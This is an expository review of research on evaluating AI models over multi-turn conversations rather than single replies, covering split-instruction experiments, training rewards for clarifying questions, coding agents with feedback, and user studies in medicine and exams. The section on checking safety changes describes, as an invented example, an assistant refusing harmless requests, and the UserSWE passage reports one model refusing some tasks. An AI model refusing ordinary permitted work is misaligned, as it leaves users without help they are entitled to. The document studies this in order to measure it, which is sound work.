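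Training can reduce the drop in scores after earlier turns. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 more conversations that they had generated. Its score after earlier turns rose from 10.0 to 24.1, and its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. Its AlpacaEval score rose only from 23.9 to 25.1, so a developer who ran just the single-turn test would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.7 to 61.4. When the researchers instead added 20,000 conversations at a later training stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, its score after earlier turns rose from 37.4 to 43.4 and its MMLU score did not fall.

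Some of the gain came simply from more chat data. Training on a mixed set of 10,000 conversations raised the early version's score on later turns from 10.0 to 20.7. Training on the same set with every conversation cut to one exchange raised it to 16.9.

### Final requests that depend on earlier ones

*TurnWise* probably understates how much a conversation matters, because each of its final requests makes sense alone, and the assistant could answer it well while ignoring everything before it. Graf and colleagues needed such requests so that they could compare each one with an equivalent single-turn request. But a real user might ask for a laptop for travel, add a limit of $900, and finish with "Which of those two is better?", which the assistant can't answer without the earlier messages.

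*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured how often a user's final message leaves out information given earlier in the conversation. It searched for words that signal nine kinds of information, such as a budget, a place, a deadline or a correction. In 50% of 670 commercial conversations with several user messages, the user had given at least one kind earlier that was missing from the final message. In PRISM, a public collection of 7,463 conversations with research participants, the figure was 45%. In both collections, it rose to more than 70% when the user had sent at least five messages. These figures are rough because the search misses requirements that users phrase in unexpected ways and counts some that they may have abandoned.

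People also tend to continue an earlier task rather than start a new one. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people use chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and sorted their messages by how each related to earlier ones. About 76% of the messages after the opening request extended or deepened the earlier task, and 17% started a completely new one. Participants had a ten-minute window for each task and annotated their thoughts as they went, so they may have stayed with a topic longer than usual.

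Tests in which requests depend more on earlier turns have found clearer drops in performance. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes MT-Eval, a 2024 benchmark in which users refine earlier requests or refer back to information from previous turns. Most models did significantly worse on it than on single-turn versions of its tasks. Their errors accumulated, and they did worse when the relevant information was further back in the conversation. Those models are now old, but such tasks test skills that *TurnWise* doesn't require.

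### Checking that a safety change has not reduced utility

Alignment researchers often use helpfulness scores to check that a safety change has not made an assistant less useful. For example, Yuan and colleagues did so for GPT-5's safety training, but none of their test conversations continued past the graded reply.

Suppose a developer makes such a change and has a judge model compare the new version with the old one on AlpacaEval's 805 requests. The new version wins 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points if the judge returns simple wins and losses. This result rules out a large loss on first replies to requests like these, but ruling out a drop to 48% would take about 2,400 requests.

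The average can also hide a small number of serious failures. If the new version refuses 16 harmless requests that the old one answered, and is equally good on the other 789, its win rate falls from 50% to 49%, which is well within the margin of error. Counting refusals separately would reveal the problem. It also helps to include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about the safe dose of a painkiller, because a general test set may contain few of them.

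A perfect score on first replies doesn't show how the assistant handles later ones. Suppose the safety change has no effect on first replies but makes the assistant refuse 3% of harmless requests after that, perhaps because a worrying word earlier in the chat makes it cautious. The single-turn score would stay the same, but a conversation with five exchanges would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.97⁴) of at least one unnecessary refusal.

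This example is invented, but one kind of score can change a lot without the other. The fine-tuned Olmo model's score after earlier turns more than doubled, while its AlpacaEval score hardly changed. Another change to a model could lower its score after earlier turns and also have little effect on its AlpacaEval score.

Single-turn safety scores also need checking against scores from conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the rank correlation between models' safety scores on isolated requests and in conversations was 0.73. GLM-4-32B came sixth on isolated requests and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two parts of the test cover different material, which may explain some of the changes in rank.

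### Histories written in advance

A fixed-history test could catch some of these later refusals with little extra work. The developer has to write or collect the earlier turns only once, both versions of the assistant still receive identical text, and the developer doesn't need a simulated user. The history can also include whatever the developer wants to test, such as a budget that the user mentioned six messages ago or a harmless question after a discussion of overdoses.

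The assistant, however, has to continue from replies it didn't write. If those replies contain a mistake that it would never have made, the test measures how well the assistant recovers from that mistake. If they are better than its own would have been, the test misses the problems that the assistant's own replies would have caused. *TurnWise* has both problems, because GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B each continue from GPT-4 Turbo's replies.

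The evidence is mixed on how much it matters which model writes the conversation history. Graf and colleagues rewrote the history with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of Olmo 3 7B. No score moved by more than two points, and the six kept their order against GPT-4 Turbo. But all six were versions of one model, and the final requests didn't depend on the history.

Who wrote the earlier reply seemed to matter more on Arena, where real users wrote the follow-ups. After a vote, the site passes the winning reply to the next two models as part of the conversation. LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on second votes than on first ones, but that the decline was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The models may be better at continuing text in their own style, or Gemini models may have won those earlier rounds because the topics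 suited them and kept doing well for the same reason. The same comparison gave no consistent result for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Developers can avoid borrowed replies by scripting only the user's messages and letting each assistant write its own replies, as MT-Bench does. An assistant's early mistakes can then affect its later replies, but the scripted messages may not fit the assistant's replies. For example, the tenant's scripted message "It's in Scotland, and I moved out in March" answers the questions at the end of reply B. Reply A contains no questions, so the assistant that wrote it would have to guess what to do with the same message.

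## What changes when a task unfolds over several turns?

The tenant asks for an email without mentioning that the flat is in Scotland. If the assistant drafts one anyway and the tenant mentions Scotland two messages later, the assistant has to identify the legal deadline in its draft as a guess and remove it. A single-turn test never requires this correction. To measure how well models make it, researchers need two versions of the same task, one that gives every detail at the start and one that reveals the details gradually.

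### One instruction in several pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from existing single-turn tests. They had a language model split each instruction into "shards", each containing one fact or requirement. One maths problem asks how much profit Josh made on a house that he bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000, if the repairs raised its value by 150%. In the split version, a simulated user first mentions that a friend called Josh sold his home and asks about the profit. The price, the repairs and the rise in value follow in separate messages. They checked every set of shards by hand and dropped any instruction on which scores fell by more than a fifth when a model got all the shards in one prompt.

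GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. Nothing in the assistant's prompt indicated that more details would follow. The assistant could ask a question or attempt an answer at any point, and only its best attempt counted towards its score. This gave it several chances in a conversation, but only one when it received the full instruction at once.

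The experiment covered six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, table captions, and summaries of about twenty documents. Fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each of roughly 600 instructions ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Only the summaries needed a judge model. For the other tasks, the researchers ran the code or compared the answer with a reference, so a judge's preferences can't explain those results.

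### What the controls rule out

A lower score in conversation could come from the rewording of the instruction, or from the model forgetting what the user had written earlier. Laban and colleagues tested the first possibility by listing all the pieces of the reworded instruction in one prompt. To test the second, they ran one version in which a final message repeated every piece, and another in which the user repeated all the earlier pieces in each new message. The table shows average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

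| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Rewording explains little of the loss in performance. Across all 15 models and six tasks, models given the requirements as a list scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction. Forgetting explains more, since a final message restating every requirement recovered about half of the loss. But the two models tested with this recap still did much worse than with a fresh prompt. The main difference was that the conversation also contained their own earlier replies. The recap is also hard to use in a real product, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

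Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification didn't help much either, raising its average by about one point.

### A fall of 25 points or of 39%?

The paper's introduction reports an average fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% of the starting score. Its abstract reports a fall of 39%, and the full results support that figure. Laban and colleagues divided the score in conversation by the score with a full prompt for each model and task, and these ratios average 61%.

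The plain averages of the same results are about 66 with a full prompt and 40 in conversation. They are lower than 90 and 65 partly because captions and summaries score poorly in both formats. But even on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the averages are 84 and 49. Laban and Hayashi (2025) posted the preprint under the same title, and one of its captions gives a third figure, 35%.

In conversation, stronger models' scores fell almost as much as weaker models' did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest with full prompts, lost 36%, and Llama-3.1-8B, which scored lowest, lost 38%.

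### Equal averages, unequal reliability

An average can fall because a model no longer produces good answers, or because it produces them less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate the two by running each instruction ten times and calculating:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose two assistants each write the same table caption ten times.

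| Assistant | Ten scores, in order | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55, 55, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 65, 65 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Y | 10, 10, 40, 55, 65, 70, 75, 85, 95, 95 | 60 | 95 | 85 |

X and Y have identical averages, but a user of X always gets a mediocre caption, while a user of Y has a one-in-five chance of an excellent one and the same chance of a useless one.

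Splitting the instructions across several turns lowered the models' aptitude by about 15% and raised their unreliability by 112%. In conversation, a model's scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average.

These measures are crude for tasks with only right and wrong answers. Two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to five loses no aptitude, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. So the small fall in aptitude means that the models could still solve most of the problems occasionally, which is of little use to someone who has only one conversation.

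Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from the models' word choice, reduced unreliability to 7 or less for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with full prompts, but it stayed at about 30 in conversation. A one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. A developer who runs each test conversation only once may therefore get a result that reflects chance.

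### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues searched the logs for causes. In coding and maths, the only tasks where the timing of the first answer varied much, scores averaged 31 points when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to make assumptions about missing details, and the models often kept these assumptions when later messages conflicted with them. Answers also got longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a full prompt, which suggests that they contained leftover code from earlier versions.

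The models also underused documents from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations were to documents from that message, and only 8% were to documents from the second message.

These patterns don't prove that early guesses caused the failures, since a model might guess early on problems it would have got wrong anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of earlier replies directly. They took finished conversations from five models, replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded, while 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these outcomes would probably also have changed if the model had rewritten its final reply with the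 earlier replies left in place.

Across all six tasks, deleting the replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Splitting the instructions had lowered the same models' scores by 18.6 points on average, ranging from 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Relying too heavily on earlier replies therefore seems to explain only part of the drop. The effect of deleting them also varied by task. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points, but coding scores fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier code was worth keeping. Filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so the benefit did not come simply from shortening the conversation.

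### Does the model misread the user?

A rival explanation comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. For a response R, a conversation C and each possible intention I, they write:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

A model's chance of giving the right response in a conversation depends on how likely it is to infer the user's intention and how likely it is to respond correctly when that intention is clear. Suppose a model solves 95% of clearly stated problems but identifies the right problem in only 60% of conversations. If a misreading never leads to the right answer, the model will succeed in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of conversations.

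On this view, it is reasonable for the model to guess early, because training rewards a useful draft more than repeated questions. Problems begin when the user sends another fragment of the request and the model treats it as approval of the draft.

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues added a "mediator" model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. GPT-5.2's reported average was 92.7% with full prompts (though its four task scores average 91.1%), 48.5% with split instructions, and 72.6% when the mediator was added. Retrieving facts from earlier messages helped much less than rewriting the conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, a memory tool that retrieved these facts raised the score from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

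But the mediator's success fits both explanations. It followed rules that another model had derived from a few failed conversations, and one rule was to use only what the user had provided and ignore the assistant's replies. Its rewriting therefore removed the assistant's wrong attempts along with the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks information that the model needs. Missing information can't be the whole problem here, since a simulated user who has given every piece has revealed every requirement, and the mediator recovered most of them from the same conversation.

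### Is gradual disclosure artificial?

Few people would explain a house sale in four separate messages. Liu and colleagues also call the simulated user "lazy" because it reveals the next piece of information without correcting the assistant's wrong assumptions. They describe the order of the pieces as random, but according to Laban and colleagues, the user model selected each piece to fit the conversation. Liu and colleagues still found large drops in performance when they put the pieces in a logical order.

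Laban and colleagues tested whether the small size of the pieces caused the unreliability by dividing each of 31 instructions into two to eight parts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two parts, and further splitting made little difference. But each instruction had eight requirements, so even half of one was fairly complicated. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which annotators had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface and revealed every detail only 34% of the time. This suggests that people often leave details out, but not that they supply the rest piece by piece.

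Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test and argue that it probably understates the problem, since real users also misunderstand things and give up. But it could also overstate the problem. A real tenant who spotted the wrong deadline might point it out at once, which their simulated user rarely did.

The drop also depends on the type of task. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received the whole text. Each sentence can mostly be translated alone, but a new requirement for a program may change all of the code. This may be why *TurnWise*, whose final requests made sense without the earlier messages, found much smaller drops.

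### Rewarding the conversation instead of the reply

Training may encourage models to answer too soon. In standard training on human preferences, the reward depends only on the next reply. Suppose a user asks for a letter about a flat, and the deadline in the letter depends on where the flat is. If a grader gives 0.8 to a complete letter with a guessed deadline and 0.4 to a reply that asks for the location, the model learns to guess, even if asking would have led to a better letter.

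Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens after it. A simulated user continues the conversation for up to a few turns, several times over, and the reward is the average result:

reward for a reply = average over continuations of (task score + judge's score for interactivity − length penalty)

The length penalty, which can't exceed 1, discourages the model from wasting the user's time. A question can now earn a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better result.

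In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's preferences. A judge model scoring helpfulness scores the first reply higher because it looks more complete, although the code is wrong. The new reward scores the question much higher. This is only one case, but a single-turn test can't detect this kind of mistake.

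The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward. Its success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding tasks and from 11.0% to 16.5% on competition maths. Telling the original model to ask questions, without training it, gave 11.0% on coding and 12.5% on maths. In a writing study with 201 people, participants finished about 10% sooner with the trained model than with the original model. But the trained model sometimes asked questions when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% before training.

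*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a different method, which needs no stronger model as a teacher. It first trains a model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has every piece of the task. The same model then acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees all the pieces in one prompt, while the student sees them spread over a conversation that includes its own replies. Training pushes the student's word-by-word probabilities for the final answer towards the teacher's.

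The method worked well on school maths. Llama-3.1-8B's score in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it originally scored with all the pieces in one prompt. The first stage of training, which taught the model to wait, raised the score only to 55.6% on its own. The larger Phi-4 rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% with one prompt. Across five models, the trained versions reached 92% to 100% of the original one-prompt score, which counts against the claim that training can't close the gap. A little further training also produced large gains on database queries and tool calls.

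The smallest model's score on single prompts fell by 7.6 points as a result. The simulated user was also cooperative and eventually supplied every missing detail. In a small extra test, Chen and colleagues had the user give false values and correct them later, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as before. A judge in a single-turn test would miss these gains because it would see only a short reply asking for more information, which it might well mark down.

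### When the user changes the request

Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user reveals a detail, changes one, or moves from a related task to a new one. A user might look for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn, and then want to book a table. The last message always leads to a task from an existing benchmark, so the researchers can check the final answer automatically.

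The main experiment used each kind of change twice. These are GPT-5.5's scores:

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed later | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

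The model's score on school maths fell strikingly, from 99.0% with a single prompt to 80.5% over several turns. Its score on software repairs fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50 that could easily be chance.

When late details were the only complication, GPT-5.5 lost only three points in maths and GPT-5.1 lost one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on split maths problems, even though it is newer than GPT-5.1. The design of the test therefore seems to matter more than the age of the model. Tack and colleagues added only two late details, and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which make it clear that the request has changed.

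Some of the worst scores had little to do with understanding the user. On software repairs, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, Grok 4.20 from 84% to zero, and Mistral Large 3 from 56% to zero. Agents could make 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues found that several, including GPT-5.1, used all of them, mostly to search files. Fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited any code. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200 because it often reached 100, scored 76% in both formats. Developers can't tell from a score of zero under these conditions whether the agent understood the request.

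Tack and colleagues measured understanding separately by asking GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn of a maths conversation. A judge model marked 98% of its statements correct after the user had revealed two details, 96% after the user had changed two details, and 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. GPT-5.1 was therefore better at following new or changed details than at identifying the current task after a switch.

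In another test, the researchers restated the full current request at every turn. After two switches of task, this raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single prompt. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from failing to track the user's current request. The remaining five points suggest that earlier material in the conversation can interfere even when the request is clear, though with 100 tasks a gap of that size could be due to chance.

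### First attempts that feedback can rescue

Later messages have mostly made things harder in the examples so far, but they can also help an assistant repair a bad first attempt, and a single-turn test misses this too. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks. A simulated user opens with a complaint, which may be vague or include a wrong guess about the cause. After each turn, the program runs the tests, and the user answers the agent's question or describes the most serious remaining problem. The agent gets five turns for a task with one bug and eight for a task with two.

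The table shows the four leading agents. The first column gives their results on a separate set of 42 ordinary single-turn tasks, and the other columns give the share of the 72 tasks they had solved by each turn.

| Agent | Single-turn tasks | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
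| Grok-4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead on single-turn tasks and after the first turn, but by the eighth turn it was last of the four models, while GPT-6-Astra had moved from last to first. The final order is uncertain because only four tasks separate first from last and each score has a margin of error of about nine points. Fable also refused some tasks, which counted as failures. The loss of its large early lead is a more dependable result than the final order.

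Which agent is best depends on how much the user minds extra turns. *UserSWE* also reports a score that gives (K + 1 − k) / K points for a task solved on turn k of K. A turn that changes no code counts as half a turn. A fix on the first of five turns earns 1 point, and one on the third earns 0.6. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 comes first with 0.640, followed by Fable with 0.593, while GPT-6-Astra drops to fourth with 0.561.

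Repeated attempts alone can't explain GPT-6-Astra's recovery. If its chance of solving a task had stayed at the first-turn average of 12.5%, it would have solved about 49% of the tasks in five independent attempts, but it had solved 77.8% by the fifth turn. Later messages gave it feedback on its mistakes, but they could also clarify a vague complaint. In 22 of the tasks, the user raised a second bug only after the first, so an agent had little chance of finishing those in one turn.

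The simulated users also differ, which may explain why extra turns helped in *UserSWE* and hurt in the experiments with split instructions. In those experiments, the user supplied the next requirement but rarely mentioned that the last answer was wrong. In *UserSWE*, the user's messages depend on which tests the code has failed. A developer could measure the value of that feedback by running each conversation twice with the same new details, removing the descriptions of failures from one version.

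## Do good replies lead to good results for real users?

A language model played the user in almost all of these conversations. Real people may leave out details that a simulated user would mention, and they may ignore a correct answer or catch a wrong one. To measure the combined effect, researchers compare AI-alone accuracy with user-AI accuracy. The first is how often a model is right when it gets the whole question directly, and the second is how often a person is right after discussing the question with the model.

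Mina Lee and colleagues argued for testing models with people in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023), which covered five types of task. In one, people answered exam questions with a model's help, but there were only 30 questions. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) had 243 people write programs with help from models of different strengths. Models with higher scores on coding benchmarks made people more productive, mainly by saving them time, but the gains in productivity were not proportional to the differences in score.

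### Ten medical cases and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, describes a much larger test. Three doctors wrote ten cases in which someone falls ill in everyday life and has to decide what to do. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right action for each case, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

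The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults to play the patients in up to two cases each. Three groups could each consult one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

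| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models averaged 94.9% on their own, but their users got barely a third of the answers right. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

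The chatbots didn't help people choose a course of action either. Fewer than 44.2% of their users chose correctly, about the same as in the control group. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on this question, so accuracy had less room to drop when people used them. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

### What users left out and what they didn't take up

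The table shows two separate losses. The share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition was 18 to 32 percentage points lower in the conversation than with the full case. At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message lacked information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to gallstones.

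Two participants given the headache case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The second answer was right, because the case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were so similar. But only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the first reply may have been wrong because the model lacked a detail it could have asked about.

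Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one they finally accepted. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the chatbots had enough medical knowledge to ask for missing details but no training objective for doing so. If so, training that rewards the result of a conversation, as *CollabLLM* does, might reduce the first loss.

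The problem also arises in financial advice. An article from MIT Sloan describes a typical request for advice on where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. Models gave better advice when the prompt also included details such as retirement age, living costs and the risk of losing income.

The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

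The scoring probably exaggerates this second loss. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a participant who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%. But the control group was scored the same way and did better, and chatbot users did no better than the control group on the question about what to do, which had only one right answer.

Getting chatbots to mention a relevant condition more often would not be enough by itself. Suppose a newer chatbot asked better questions and mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. If people still took up its suggestions about half the time, as GPT-4o's users did at best, only about 50% of their final answers would be right. The control group may have done about as well with a search engine.

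Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. For several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching exam questions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, and it found different cases hard than people did.

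### Exam questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made the comparison simpler by using questions with a single right answer, 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. About half had to try each question themselves before opening the chat, while the others could go straight to the chatbot. The full collection has 7,336 conversations.

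AI-alone accuracy depended heavily on the test format. Leaderboard tests often require a model to reply with only the letter of its chosen answer. Accuracy measured this way differed from user-AI accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as they would in a chat, and had GPT-4o extract the chosen option, the difference fell to 10 points. Developers can therefore remove about half of the error without recruiting anyone, by letting models answer in tests as they would in a chat.

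The size of the gap between models matters when a developer has to choose one. In the AI-alone test with free-text answers, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among those who tried the question first. The AI-alone test would still have identified the better model, but a developer might accept a loss of 5 points to get a model small enough to run on a phone, and would be much less likely to accept a loss of 25.

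The gap between the two models shrank partly because people using the stronger model often got less accurate answers than it gave alone, and people sometimes corrected the weaker one. With GPT-4o, user-AI accuracy was lower than AI-alone accuracy on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user got a question wrong even though the model, working alone, had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In most of these conversations, the user had not copied or closely reworded the exam question. Many users had asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

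The first loss was therefore larger than the second in *ChatBench*, while the two were about equal for GPT-4o in the medical study. This may be because *ChatBench* used multiple-choice questions. Someone who reads that the answer is 559 only has to find 559 among four options, but a patient who reads about three possible illnesses has to judge which one fits.

Unlike the patients in the medical study, people in *ChatBench* benefited from the chatbots overall. Those who tried each question alone first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who got 50 out of 100 questions right alone would get 72 right with the chatbot, gaining 27 and losing 5.

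### Predicting which questions people will get right

A developer may also want to know where users will struggle, such as which topics an assistant needs more work on. Chang and colleagues looked at this by comparing the two kinds of accuracy question by question. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who tried the question themselves first.

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because only a limited number of people answered each question. If 80% of all users would get a question right and ten people try it, anywhere from six to ten could easily answer correctly. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if this kind of chance variation had been the only difference between people's accuracy and the model's free-text accuracy.

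Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. AI-alone accuracy accounted for about 20% of the differences between questions in user-AI accuracy. If the two had measured the same thing, it would have accounted for 77% to 88%. Adding people's unaided accuracy on each question raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63, so much depended on the conversation itself.

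### Would newer models help people more?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and *ChatBench* used models from the same year. Today's assistants are much more capable, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help users or only widen the gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them.

Later trials suggest that both can happen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training access to several leading models from mid-2025. These participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and were about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Yet the models alone often did better than the people using them. The sample was small, and ten people did all the written and multiple-choice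 tasks.

Language models also helped medical students make correct diagnoses. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the assisted students were right and none of the others were.

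That case suggests why the medical study with the public found no benefit. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which people could recognise or look up without a chatbot, so chatbot users had less room to improve on the control group. Medical students also probably know better than most patients which symptoms to report, which would reduce the first loss.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

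Older research found much the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with systems older than today's leading models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. On tasks where models have overtaken their users, a rise in the accuracy of the AI alone may therefore lead to a smaller rise in what people achieve with it.

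People can still improve on a model's answers if they have information that it lacks. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could use an assistant that searched the manual and answered from relevant passages, and they could also read the manual themselves. They were more accurate than the assistant was when it received each original question once. They reworded questions, split them up and sometimes pasted in passages they had found. No group had only the manual, so it's unclear how much of their success came from the assistant.

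### Practice and real problems

In Froma and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of language models did no better than others. The biology novices also often fell short of the models alone, although ten of them worked on the study for two months, alternating between tasks with and without the models. More practice with chatbots might still help, especially if someone taught people what to include.

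Acting out a case also differs from being ill. Participants in the medical study had every symptom written down in front of them, which should have made it easier for them than for a real patient to give a complete account. But they felt no pain or fear, and someone earning £2.25 for an online study may take less care than someone worried about a real headache. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

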